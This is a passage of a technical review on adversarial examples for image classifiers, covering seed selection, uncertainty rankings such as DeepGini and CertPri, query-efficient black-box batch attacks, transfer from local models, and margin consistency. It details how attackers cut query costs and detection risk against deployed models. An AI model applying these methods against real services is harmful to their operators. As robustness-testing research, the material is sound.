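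The separation score has the opposite defect because it contains no gradient. It is closely related to the logit margin. If the network assigns x̂ to another class, the outputs for the two classes must swap order between x and x̂. Together they must shift by at least the seed's logit margin, so one of them must shift by at least half of it. In the example, the logit margin is 2, so the separation must be at least 1, and it is 1.5. A tiny separation therefore implies a tiny logit margin, unless the network assigns x̂ to the seed's class. If the dataset contains a dog picture that the network confidently classifies as a cat, a secure cat picture may have almost the same outputs and look fragile.

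Huang and colleagues describe the outputs as probabilities, but they presumably used logits, because they report average losses of more than 50 and a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. The choice affects the gradient score. Once a network is very confident, its probabilities barely change, so their gradients shrink towards zero whatever the distance to the boundary.

### Weighting by data density

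Huang and colleagues select seeds by both fragility and how common similar inputs are. They adopt an existing measure of reliability that adds up the local robustness of all regions, weighting each by how often its inputs occur in operation. An adversarial example next to a very unusual image adds little to the expected number of failures, so they prefer seeds from regions where inputs are common.

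Huang and colleagues estimate how crowded a region is by training a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and gives an uncertainty for each number. They place a bell curve on every compressed training image, as wide as its uncertainty, and add the curves up. A seed's density is the height of this sum at the seed's position. They acknowledge that this assumes future inputs resemble the training data.

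The selection then has four steps:

1. Compute the density and one of the two scores for every candidate.
2. Rescale both quantities to a common range.
3. Rank the candidates by the product of the two.
4. Take as many from the top as the budget allows.

With the separation score, the rescaling must also reverse the order of the scores, or the product would favour the most robust seeds. The published steps do not include this reversal.

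Multiplying density by vulnerability lets a high value of one make up for a low value of the other. A seed with density 0.9 and vulnerability 0.3 scores 0.27 and ranks above one with density 0.3 and vulnerability 0.8, which scores 0.24. A tester who only wants to find adversarial examples with as little effort as possible would choose the second seed. Zhi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Seed selection for testing deep neural networks*, found this kind of compromise across seven testing tools. Selecting for a single goal gave the best seeds for that goal, while selecting for several goals gave a more balanced improvement.

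Huang and colleagues also retrained networks on the adversarial examples they had found. On MNIST, 5,000 examples from 1,000 selected seeds raised their measure of overall robustness to 96.7%, and 50,000 examples from all 10,000 seeds raised it only a little further, to 99.1%. They credit this efficiency to the selection of seeds. But PGD examples also gave most of their benefit with only 5,000 examples, reaching 84.1%, compared with 90.5% for 50,000, and the researchers report no control run of their own method with 5,000 examples from random seeds. Their robustness measure also favors their method over PGD, because it uses typical inputs with barely visible changes, the kind of example their method produces for training.

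### How well the scores predict failure probability

Huang and colleagues compared the scores with estimated failure probabilities for 1,000 balls on five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (faces of celebrities). Their plots show the logarithm of the failure probability, which is higher for less robust balls and so should rise with the gradient score and fall with the separation score. In absolute value, the correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 for the gradient score and from 0.56 to 0.79 for the separation score.

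These correlations are good for scores that take so little compute, and the score computed without gradients does about as well. Treated as linear correlations, they explain only 31% to 62% of the variation in the logarithm. Testers can therefore use the scores to choose a group of seeds that is more fragile on average, but not to tell with any confidence which of two seeds is weaker. The correlations are also well below the rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.975 that Xu and colleagues later found between estimated distance and PGD steps. However, the targets differ, and Xu and colleagues divided the gap by the gradient, while each of Huang and colleagues' scores uses roughly one of the two.

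In the revised paper, Huang and colleagues selected seeds by separation and density and compared them with random seeds. The table gives the average logarithm of the failure probability and the average density.

| Dataset | Log failure probability, random | Log failure probability, selected | Density, random | Density, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −64.67 | −22.12 | 0.0034 | 0.0293 |
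| Fashion-MNIST | −14.98 | −1.24 | 0.0033 | 0.0226 |
| SVHN | −53.34 | −8.27 | 0.0032 | 0.0132 |
| CIFAR-10 | −13.77 | −2.49 | 0.0033 | 0.0397 |
| CelebA | −17.68 | −1.59 | 0.0034 | 0.0118 |

The selected seeds were bound to have a higher density, because density was one of the two selection criteria. The result for robustness is a real test, because Huang and colleagues chose the seeds using the separation score and then estimated the failure probability independently. If the logarithms are natural, a typical random CIFAR-10 seed has a failure probability of about one in a million, and a typical selected seed about 8%. No group of seeds was chosen by separation alone, so we can't tell how much of this difference comes from the separation score and how much from density.

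### What selection did for the search

Huang and colleagues tried both groups of seeds with three search methods: PGD, coverage-guided testing and their own genetic algorithm. Coverage-guided testing, borrowed from software engineering, alters inputs to activate parts of the network that earlier tests did not activate. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered copies, recombines the best and mutates them. The yield is the share of generated test inputs that are adversarial examples. For an attack that returns one altered image per seed, the yield is also the share of seeds for which the attack succeeds.

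| Search method | Dataset | Yield, random seeds | Yield, selected seeds | Seconds, random | Seconds, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | MNIST | 0.422 | 0.785 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| PGD | SVHN | 0.951 | 0.989 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Coverage-guided | MNIST | 0.0002 | 0.030 | 249 | 81 |
| Coverage-guided | CIFAR-10 | 0.150 | 0.449 | 6,678 | 1,823 |
| Coverage-guided | CelebA | 0.080 | 0.286 | 972 | 2,066 |
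| Genetic algorithm | MNIST | 0.208 | 0.676 | 74 | 204 |
| Genetic algorithm | SVHN | 0.843 | 0.989 | 154 | 238 |
| Genetic algorithm | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 352 | 709 |

Selection could not have helped PGD on CIFAR-10. The yield is an average over seeds, so if an attack succeeds on every seed in the pool, every subset has a yield of 1. When an attack succeeds on a share r of random seeds, selection can multiply the yield by at most 1/r. For PGD on MNIST that limit is 2.4, and selection multiplied the yield by 1.9. On SVHN the limit is 1.05.

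The CIFAR-10 result also shows that failure probability can matter very little to a gradient attack. Random sampling would find an error tens of thousands of times more often around the selected seeds than around the random ones, yet PGD fooled the network on every seed in both groups. Coverage-guided testing depends far more on errors being common because it does not follow the loss gradient towards an error, and its yield tripled with the selected seeds.

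Even where every seed is attackable, attacks on fragile seeds could still succeed in fewer steps. Huang and colleagues did not report the number of steps to the first success, and PGD's running time hardly changed, as one would expect if it ran for a fixed number of steps. So the experiment provides good evidence about how often a search succeeds, but only weak evidence about how much computation an attack needs.

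The genetic algorithm's running time rose on four of the five datasets. On MNIST the yield more than tripled, but the time nearly tripled, so the yield per second improved by only about a fifth. On CIFAR-10 the search took twice as long for the same yield. A likely reason for the longer times is that the algorithm doesn't stop at its first adversarial example. Once most of the population is adversarial, it tries to make the changes less visible until the results stop improving or it reaches a limit. An easy seed gets to this second phase sooner and may spend longer in it. Coverage-guided testing became faster on four datasets, but its running time doubled on CelebA.

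The size of these gains differed between versions of the experiments. In an earlier version, selection raised PGD's yield on MNIST from 0.205 to 0.986, a much larger gain than in the revision, but raised the yield of coverage-guided testing on CIFAR-10 only from 0.196 to 0.221. Selection barely changed the genetic algorithm's running times in that version. It never lowered the yield in either version, but a tester could not have used one version's results to predict the benefit for a particular dataset and method in the other.

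Selection should matter most on adversarially trained networks, where many seeds resist attack. Huang and colleagues attacked such networks too, but they compared their complete method (selected seeds plus a genetic algorithm) with standard attacks on seeds of ordinary density. Their yield was 0.865 on CIFAR-10, against 0.455 for PGD, and 0.968 on CelebA, against 0.372. The selected seeds probably account for much of the difference, because the genetic algorithm had no clear advantage over PGD when both started from random seeds on ordinary networks. Running PGD from the selected seeds would have shown whether they do.

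### Inputs the network already gets wrong

Software engineers have a larger literature on a neighbouring problem. They have a pile of unlabelled inputs and can pay people to label only some of them, so they want to label those the network has misclassified. *DeepGini* (2019) introduced a widely used score for this, computed from the class probabilities:

score = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The score is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes tie. The two handwritten fours would score 0.10 and 0.31, so DeepGini and PeacePact would rank them in the same order. The evaluation of DeepGini mixed already generated adversarial examples with the ordinary test images. It tested whether DeepGini moved misclassified inputs to the front, but not whether it could find images from which an attack could start.

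Huang and colleagues found that DeepGini was no better than chance at choosing seeds. On CIFAR-10, the average logarithm of the failure probability was −14.82 for its seeds and −13.77 for random ones, and on MNIST the two were within half a unit of each other. They explain that DeepGini tends to select misclassified images, which tend to be untypical. This accounts for the low density of its seeds but not for their robustness, since PeacePact's results suggest that images with nearly tied classes should be far more fragile than average. The separation score also selects images with small logit margins, and it did very well on the same networks. Density weighting may explain the difference, or something in how Huang and colleagues applied DeepGini, but their comparison does not show which, so it is not enough to dismiss uncertainty scores as seed indicators.

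*CertPri* comes closer to measuring robustness. Zheng, Chen and Jin (2023), in *CertPri*, start from the idea that a network pushes a correctly classified input firmly into one class, where further movement is difficult, while a misclassified input has features of several classes and moves easily. They therefore ask how far an input must change for the network to become *more* confident in its current prediction. If the top probability is p, the target is p · [1 + log(1 + p)], with a ceiling of 1. An input at 0.5 has to reach about 0.70. The required change is at least

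(target − p) / L,

where L is the steepest slope nearby, and inputs with the smallest bound go to the front. This is the calculation behind CLEVER turned round, since CLEVER bounds the change needed to overturn a prediction. Zheng and colleagues estimate L from 60 sampled gradients per input, where the original CLEVER used 512,000 for each rival class. They call the bound certified, but an estimated slope cannot certify anything, and Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER applies here as well.

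CertPri is good at finding errors. On a scale where 1 means that every misclassified input is ranked ahead of all correctly classified ones, it averaged 0.904 on classification tasks, compared with 0.729 for DeepGini. Zheng and colleagues also altered half of the inputs to mislead the rankings, in some cases by raising the probability of a wrong class to as much as 0.99. CertPri scored 0.883 on these sets. DeepGini fell to 0.536, as expected, because it treats confidence as a sign of correctness.

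In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) rank adversarial inputs that an attack has already generated, for testers who cannot see inside the network. They train a small network to imitate the target, make many slightly damaged copies of the imitation, and count how many copies disagree with the imitation about each input. They then test the target first on the inputs that cause the most disagreement. This method had the highest fault-detection rate in 12 of 24 settings, but its average rate was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for random selection. A few of the reported rates exceed 1, which the definition does not allow. On a measure of how early errors appear in the list, the method scored between 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as a random order. The method could not reduce the effort of finding adversarial examples, because the attack comes before the ranking.

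An image that the network confidently misclassifies belongs at the top of a list of probable errors but not on a list of good seeds, because there is no correct prediction to overturn. PeacePact doesn't fully separate the two because it counts any change of prediction. If altering a misclassified image with two nearly tied classes changes the prediction, the new prediction may be the correct one.

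The lists also differ among correctly classified images, because uncertainty scores ignore the gradient. In the earlier example, one input has a logit gap of 2 and a margin of 0.4, and the other has a gap of 1 and a margin of 1. With only two classes, their top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.73, so their DeepGini scores are 0.21 and 0.39. DeepGini therefore ranks the second input higher, although an attacker should start with the first because its margin is smaller.

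The largest recent comparison of such rankings, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does not settle this question. It tested 15 rankings, including DeepGini, in 1,640 scenarios that covered finding errors, estimating accuracy and choosing data for retraining. Rankings designed to estimate accuracy did worse at it than rankings that simply favour varied inputs, and others also outperformed the rankings designed for retraining. If a ranking's intended purpose is such a poor guide to what it does best, an error-finding score might also pick good seeds, but a tester would have to measure that with an actual attack.

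## Batch attacks: finding the cheapest seeds under a query limit

Huang and colleagues counted how often a search succeeded around the seeds they had selected, but not how much work each success took. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) measured that work in queries in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. Their black-box attacker sees only the class probabilities that a target model returns, and every query takes time, costs money and adds to the risk of detection. The attacker has a large pool of seeds and wants a fixed number of adversarial examples, no matter which seeds they come from. Attacking only the easiest seeds would use the fewest queries, but the attacker must first predict how many queries each seed will need.

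### What a quota changes

Researchers usually report the average number of queries an attack needs over a whole set of seeds. Suppose five seeds would take 50, 100, 200, 1,000 and 4,000 queries. The average is 1,070, so an attacker who picks seeds at random should expect to use 1,070 queries per adversarial example, or 3,210 for three. An attacker who knew the query counts in advance would need 50 queries for one example and 350 for three.

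Suya, Evans and Tian first tried this in a 2018 conference poster, *Adversaries Don't Care About Averages*. They took 500 CIFAR-10 images of cats and tried to make a network classify them as ships, starting with the images the network already rated most likely to be ships. With AutoZOOM, an attack that estimates gradients from two queries per step, finding 50 adversarial examples this way took 3.7% of the queries needed with a random order, and 1.5 times the number needed with the best possible order.

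The group's online summary, *USENIX Security 2020*, adds the condition that all seeds are equally valuable to the attacker. This may be true for someone committing fraud with altered images, but not for testers like Huang and colleagues, who prefer seeds that resemble common inputs.

### How unequal the costs are

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya and colleagues measured how much the number of queries varied between seeds on networks without adversarial training. They used NES, which estimates the gradient by querying many randomly altered copies of an image and then takes PGD steps. Each attack had to make the network predict the class to which it had assigned the lowest probability. On ImageNet, the tenth of seeds that needed the fewest queries took 1,522 each on average, compared with 14,828 for all seeds. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 51 and 933.

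These comparisons rank the seeds in hindsight. An attacker learns which seeds need few queries only after attacking them all, so the figures are upper bounds on what a forecast could save. For a quota of a tenth of the pool, the bound is about 90% of queries on ImageNet and 95% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet averages conflict with the paper's stated limit of 10,000 queries per image. Every attack succeeded, with an average well above that limit, so the limit must have been higher in practice.

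NES succeeded on all the ImageNet seeds and 99.8% of the CIFAR-10 seeds, so the number of queries needed can vary widely even when the success rate is near 100%.

### Ordering the seeds in two phases

The attacker also has a few local models, networks trained for the same task whose gradients are available. Adversarial examples for one network often fool another, which is called transfer. An example that transfers costs a single query, so Suya and colleagues look for these first:

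1. For each seed, run up to 100 PGD steps against the local models together. This uses no queries and produces an altered image, the candidate.
2. Put the seeds whose candidates fool the most local models first. Among seeds with equal counts, put those that took the fewest PGD steps first.
3. Submit each candidate to the target once, in that order, and stop if the quota is full.
4. Order the remaining seeds by the target's loss on their candidates, smallest first. Run a black-box attack on each, starting from the candidate but staying within the perturbation limit around the original seed.

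The loss in the last step needs no further queries, because the target already returned its class probabilities in step 3. Let f(x′)ᵢ be the probability that the target gives class i for the candidate x′. If any wrong class will do, and y is the true class, then

loss = max( 0, log f(x′)_y − maxᵢ≠y log f(x′)ᵢ ).

If the attacker needs a particular wrong class t, then

loss = max( 0, maxᵢ≠t log f(x′)ᵢ − log f(x′)_t ).

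A candidate with probabilities of 0.70 for the true class and 0.20 for the runner-up has a loss of 1.25. One with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40 has a loss of 0.12, so the attacker tries it first. Networks normally turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. This loss is therefore the candidate's logit margin, which an attacker can compute from the probabilities alone.

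### What the forecasts saved

Suya and colleagues gave their most detailed results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using 1,000 seeds and counting any wrong class as a success. The local models were three small networks without adversarial training. Candidates from these models transferred directly for about 101 seeds. Finding the first ten of these took 20.4 queries in the forecast order and 100.8 in random order. The forecast helped proportionally less as the easy transfers ran out. Finding 50 took 218 queries in the forecast order and 497 in random order.

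They compared three orders for attacking the remaining seeds, using AutoZOOM as the black-box attack. The table gives the number of queries needed to find adversarial examples beyond the direct transfers.

| Order of the remaining seeds | 10 more | 20 more | 50 more | 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target loss | 1,248 | 1,560 | 2,739 | 6,229 |
| Local PGD steps | 3,465 | 4,982 | 29,203 | 51,962 |
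| Random | 26,336 | 58,247 | 150,060 | 301,635 |

The totals probably include the 1,000 queries used to check candidates. With the target loss, going from 10 to 20 further examples took only 312 more queries, so the ten easiest are very unlikely to have taken 1,248 on their own. If all three rows include the 1,000 queries, the first ten examples took about 250, 2,500 and 25,300 queries.

Even without local models, the target loss strongly predicts how many queries a seed will need on this network. Suya and colleagues also ran AutoZOOM from the original seeds, ordered by the loss on the unaltered images. Finding ten adversarial examples took 1,070 queries and finding 100 took 3,502, compared with 25,005 and 261,883 in a random order. Screening the 1,000 seeds at one query each took 1,000 of the 1,070 queries, whereas the best order in hindsight needed only 34 queries for ten examples. An attacker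 who needs so few examples would do better to screen a smaller sample.

Another comparison in the paper makes the forecast look better than it is. The full two-phase method took 20.4 queries to find the first ten adversarial examples, whereas attacking seeds in random order took 24,054. But the random-order attack spent up to 4,000 queries on each seed before moving to the next. Checking each candidate once, in random order, would have cut the total to 100.8 queries, so most of the reduction comes from trying transfers first, and only the remaining factor of five comes from the forecast.

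On ImageNet, the local forecast may not have helped find the first adversarial example. The pool had 100 seeds, and candidates transferred for only three or four of them. In a random order, the first of these would come up after 20 to 25 queries on average, and the two-phase method took 28. It found the second after 38.6 queries, when a random order would take 40 to 50. There were too few transfers to tell whether the local order was slightly useful or useless, but the large reduction from the random attacker's 15,046 queries does not depend on that order.

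### Why one query to the target helps more than many local steps

A local step count measures how quickly other networks fail near the seed, whereas the target loss measures how far the target network is from failing on the attack's starting image. The black-box attack then tries to reduce a closely related quantity, so a small target loss usually means that the attack needs fewer queries.

The local step count is even less reliable as a predictor for the black-box attack, because the only seeds left are those whose candidates failed to transfer. If a remaining seed has a low step count, its candidate fooled the local models quickly but did not fool the target, so the count has become less trustworthy for the seeds it ranks first. Each remaining seed also has a new measurement from the target, which includes the effect of the failed candidate.

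Better local models also leave harder seeds behind. When Suya and colleagues used two adversarially trained local models instead, about 407 candidates transferred. Finding the next ten adversarial examples took 2,086 queries with the remaining seeds ordered by target loss, more than the 1,248 in the table, because candidates from the easiest seeds had already transferred. Ordering the seeds by local steps took 6,009 queries, so target loss was still the better order.

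They also tried other local forecasts, including the loss and the gap between the two highest prediction scores, and found no significant difference from counting PGD steps. The weakness therefore seems to come from using a different network, rather than from the quantity measured on it. They then retrained the local models on images the target had labelled during earlier attacks, to make the models more like the target. On the MNIST network without adversarial training, this reduced the number of queries AutoZOOM needed per adversarial example from 282 to 194. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, the number rose from 276 to 459, perhaps because the images were small variations on a few seeds and the local models learned little from them.

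Ordering seeds by target loss did worse than random order in one case. On ImageNet, when AutoZOOM started from the original images and aimed for the least likely class, finding the first adversarial example took 32,490 queries in order of loss and 22,178 in random order. Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet networks overfit to natural images, which would make their outputs on unaltered photographs poor predictors of how many queries an attack needs. Another possible cause is that the least likely of 1,000 classes is far from the starting image, so the output there may be a poor guide to the rest of the search. The bad result comes from very few seeds, though. For finding five examples, ordering by loss more than halved the number of queries, from 199,595 to 89,541.

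### How the saving changes with the quota

In the five-seed example, an attacker who wants all five adversarial examples needs 5,350 queries, whatever the order of the seeds. Order also makes no difference to the total when an attacker wants adversarial examples for a whole pool and every attack succeeds. A good order leaves the seeds that need the most queries until last, but the attacker has to attack more of them as the quota approaches the size of the pool.

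On ImageNet, the two-phase method saved a smaller share of queries when more adversarial examples were needed. It used 14% of the random attacker's queries to find five and 28% to find ten. Attacking the seeds in the best order, chosen in hindsight, would still have used 12% to find ten.

Seeds on which the attack fails use up queries without filling the quota. As the quota approaches the number of attackable seeds, the saving from choosing those that need few queries shrinks to nothing, but avoiding the failing seeds can still save many queries. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the attack from the candidates succeeded on about 653 of the 1,000 seeds. The other 347 each used up the limit of 4,000 queries, or about 1.39 million together, which is 84% of the 1.66 million queries used on the whole pool. A perfect order would place these seeds last, so an attacker who wanted all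 653 adversarial examples could still save most of the queries by stopping before reaching them.

A real forecast would also lose much of that second saving, because the last attackable seeds are the hardest and probably look very similar to the hopeless ones. The attacker also doesn't know how many attackable seeds there are, so they can't tell when to stop.

The failures help explain why the target loss saved so many queries on this network. After the direct transfers, a random order includes about 0.63 hopeless seeds for every success, and attacking them uses roughly 2,500 queries. The successful attack itself takes only about 480. A forecast that only separated attackable seeds from hopeless ones would therefore cut the number of queries by more than 80%. Suya and colleagues chose this network as the hardest test of their method because starting from the candidates helped least there,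 but it was a favourable test for ordering seeds.

*RobustBlack* (2024) reports that a black-box attack called BASES succeeded on 81% of inputs for an ordinary ResNet-50, but on only 2.6% for an adversarially trained one, even with four times the usual query budget. Using more queries per seed would gain little against such a target. Xu and colleagues give hard inputs more steps because they want an adversarial example for every input, not just enough to fill a quota.

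### Similar difficulty, nearly orthogonal gradients

Suya and colleagues had also hoped to use the local models' gradients to steer the black-box attack. They compared local and target gradients on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found them nearly at right angles, with a cosine close to zero. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) had reported the same for ImageNet networks. It seems odd that networks with unrelated gradient directions should agree on which seeds are easy to attack.

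Predicting difficulty, however, requires only the distance to the boundary. The linear margin g/‖w‖ depends on the gradient's length but not its direction, so two networks with the same gap and gradient length have the same margin, even if their gradients are at right angles. One network can therefore help predict how far away the other's boundary is without showing which direction it is in.

This explains the agreement about difficulty, but not why adversarial examples transfer. If two linear classifiers had orthogonal gradients, a change along one gradient would have no effect on the other classifier. Adversarial examples transfer partly because a cosine near zero can still matter in thousands of dimensions. Suya and colleagues allowed each value of a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 0.05. Changing every value by that amount gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 2.77. If the cosine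 between this perturbation and the direction towards the target's boundary is 0.05, the image still moves 0.14 towards the boundary, not far short of the average attack distance of 0.195 on Weng and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, worked out when such a weakly aligned gradient is worth using. Their error formula implies that an estimate from q random directions in D dimensions recovers a share q/(D + q − 1) of the squared length of the true gradient, while a local gradient whose cosine with the true gradient is α recovers a share α². On ImageNet images with about 270,000 values, a local gradient with a cosine of 0.05 is as good as an estimate from about 680 random directions, each of which requires a query. On CIFAR-10's smaller images, it replaces only about eight. Cheng and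 colleagues combined the local gradient with random directions and needed far fewer queries than earlier attacks. Suya and colleagues did not use the idea because that success was with attacks that accept any wrong class, and another group had seen little gain when the attack required a particular one.

Attacks transfer more easily between networks whose gradients are aligned. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained eight pairs of small MNIST networks to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have orthogonal ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the orthogonal pairs. The size of the change matters too, because a change that goes well past one network's boundary is more likely to cross another's. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of models of the fruit fly's visual system, also compared ordinary convolutional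 networks of the same size trained from different random weights. Their gradients had an average cosine of −0.08, yet half of the attacks transferred at a fixed perturbation limit. When the researchers scaled each change to the smallest size that fooled the network it came from, the rate fell to 29%.

Noise in the gradients may also contribute. Suya and colleagues suggest that a network's gradient varies strongly with tiny changes to the input, so two networks can have unrelated gradients at a single point even when their boundaries have similar shapes. A PGD attack of up to 100 steps follows many gradients, so it may average out some of the noise.

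### Later tests and extensions

Later studies give stronger support for starting from local candidates than for ordering the seeds. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) combined local candidates with Square Attack, a newer black-box attack based on random search. With four local models available, the combination averaged 117 queries, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack alone and 1,242 for another attack that used the local models' gradients. *PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) used local models both to choose starting points and to decide which parts of an image to alter, and saved 30–60% of queries compared with attacks that had no such information. Both results concern the average number of queries per seed, and neither study orders the seeds to fill a quota.

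*SoK* also gives a reason to distrust local success as a predictor of transfer. Attacks on local models reached 100% success almost at once, while the success rate on the target was still low and rising. With one adversarially trained target, transfer peaked after about ten iterations, though the local loss kept growing for the rest of the run. An attacker who watches only the local models therefore cannot tell when a candidate is ready. *SoK* also argues for counting the running time of local computation, which in the transfer phase can reach 100,000 gradient computations per local model, with up to 100 PGD steps on each of 1,000 seeds.

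The choice of local models also matters, and the best choice differs between datasets. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) attacked targets that had no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a local model without adversarial training achieved a transfer rate of 84%, while two adversarially trained ones achieved 29% and 25%. Suya and colleagues had seen the same pattern. In Jiang and Chen's ImageNet results the order was reversed: an adversarially trained local model achieved 76% and an ordinary one 44%. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained could try several sets of local models on the first few seeds and keep the best set, as Suya and colleagues propose.

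*Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability* (Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent successor on seed selection. It scores each input by clipping the gradient of the loss and measuring the share of components that are zero. Inputs with the smallest share of zeros were on average 34.5% more susceptible to attack than random ones, and the measure carried over to other network architectures. Selecting inputs this way before a black-box attack improved on conventional query-based attacks by an average of 30.4%, with the clearest gains in success rate at small perturbation limits. That fits the CIFAR-10 results above, since attacks fail on more seeds when the limit is smaller, so selection has more seeds to avoid. Like a gradient score computed from probabilities, the measure may partly reflect the network's confidence.

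*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) shortens the attack on each seed by starting without a target class and fixing on one wrong class early. The reduction was slightly larger for images that were harder to attack, with a correlation of 0.19. If that holds within a pool of seeds, the method would slightly narrow the differences in how many queries the seeds need, which would also slightly reduce the benefit of attacking them in a good order.

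All these counts give every query the same weight. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, drop that assumption for attacks that see only the predicted class, and balance queries with low weights against those with high weights. If a service penalised queries that look like attacks, for example, the 1,000 altered images of the transfer phase could count for more than their number suggests, while checking the loss on the unaltered seeds would still count for little.

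## Margin consistency: reading vulnerability from the logit margin

Suya and colleagues saved most of their queries on one network by starting with the images that had the smallest logit margins. On ImageNet, however, a version of the same rule took longer than a random order to find its first adversarial example. A tester would therefore like to know in advance whether the logit margin is a good guide to vulnerability on a particular network. Ngnawé and colleagues worked out the exact condition for this, which they call margin consistency, and in 2024 measured how close 47 adversarially trained networks come to meeting it.

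### The condition and its proof

Write d_in for an input's input margin and d_out for its logit margin. A network is margin-consistent if, for every two inputs x₁ and x₂,

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂).

Only the order of a network's logit margins across inputs matters. Doubling every weight and bias in the network's last layer doubles all its logit margins without moving the decision boundary, so a logit margin of 2 can correspond to different distances from the boundary in different networks.

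A tester wants to identify the vulnerable inputs, those with an input margin of at most ε, by checking whether their logit margin is at most some threshold λ. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a threshold that picks out exactly these inputs exists for every ε if and only if the network is margin-consistent.

If the network is margin-consistent, then for any fixed ε, a threshold on the logit margin separates vulnerable inputs from robust ones without error. Let λ be the logit margin of the vulnerable input with the largest input margin. Every other vulnerable input has an input margin no larger than this one's, so its logit margin is at most λ. Every robust input has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above λ.

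If the network is not margin-consistent, the two margins rank some pair of inputs in different orders. In the earlier linear example, one input had a logit margin of 2 and an input margin of 0.4, and the other had a logit margin of 1 and an input margin of 1. At ε = 0.5, only the first is vulnerable. A logit-margin threshold must be at least 2 to flag it, but that threshold also flags the second, so no threshold separates the two.

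A threshold does not have to separate the same two inputs at ε = 0.3, where both are robust, or at ε = 1.2, where both are vulnerable. A network can therefore have a very good threshold at one perturbation limit and a poor one at another.

Real networks are never perfectly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measure the degree of consistency with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It compares every possible pair of inputs:

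τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when the two margins rank all inputs identically and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.75 means the logit margin orders 87.5% of pairs correctly. τ is usually lower than Spearman's correlation, the other common rank correlation, on the same data.

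### Why a smooth network can still rank inputs wrongly

It might seem that any network with a small Lipschitz constant should be margin-consistent. If L is the largest Lipschitz constant of the gaps between logits, the input margin is at least the logit margin divided by L. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds on this guarantee to flag manipulated inputs. Rearranged, it becomes

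d_out ≤ L · d_in.

This bounds the logit margin from above but not from below. With L = 10, an input with an input margin of 0.1 can have any logit margin up to 1, and one with an input margin of 0.3 can have any logit margin up to 3. If their logit margins are 0.9 and 0.5 respectively, both satisfy the bound, but ranking them by logit margin wrongly makes the first input look more robust.

If the logit margin is also at least ℓ times the input margin, it ranks two inputs correctly whenever one input margin is more than L/ℓ times the other. With L = 10 and ℓ = 5, for example, it can only misrank inputs whose input margins are within a factor of two of each other. This factor shrinks as ℓ approaches L, and the ranking is perfect when the two are equal.

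Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in adversarially trained networks. All layers but the last turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer is linear. In feature space, the distance to the boundary with a rival class is therefore exactly the logit gap divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights. These norms were similar enough across classes that using the exact feature distance instead of the logit margin raised τ by at most 0.04.

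The remaining step, from image to features, relies on the hypothesis that this part of the network acts locally as an isometry, a map that preserves distances up to a scaling factor, at least in directions that lead straight to the boundary. The factor must also be about the same for every input. Otherwise, a fragile image with a large factor could be further from the boundary in feature space than a robust image with a small one.

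To test this on the CIFAR-10 networks, they measured the distance between each image's features and those of its nearest known adversarial example. This feature distance had a τ of 0.49 to 0.83 with the input margin and 0.46 to 0.82 with the logit margin. The two networks on which the logit margin later failed had the two lowest values in both comparisons, which fits the hypothesis. But feature distance can't be the whole explanation. If it were the only link between the two margins, we would expect them to correlate less with each other than with feature distance. On one network, they had a τ of 0.78 with each other, while feature distance had a τ of only 0.66 with the input margin and 0.69 with the logit margin.

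The hypothesis also implies that a network could lose margin consistency through neural collapse. When training continues long after a network fits its training data, the features of all images in a class tend to converge on a single point. A fully collapsed network would give every image in a class the same logit margin, however far each was from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

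### Measuring input margins on 47 networks

The researchers took most of the networks from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models, and trained a few more themselves. The networks included both convolutional models and transformers. The researchers used all 10,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 1,000 images from ImageNet.

Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the input margins with an attack called FAB. Unlike PGD, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, as Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat, as DeepFool does. They ran FAB with no perturbation limit and recorded the distance to the adversarial example it found.

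These distances are upper bounds, so the team checked them against AutoAttack. For each network, the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255 should equal the AutoAttack robust accuracy at 8/255. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

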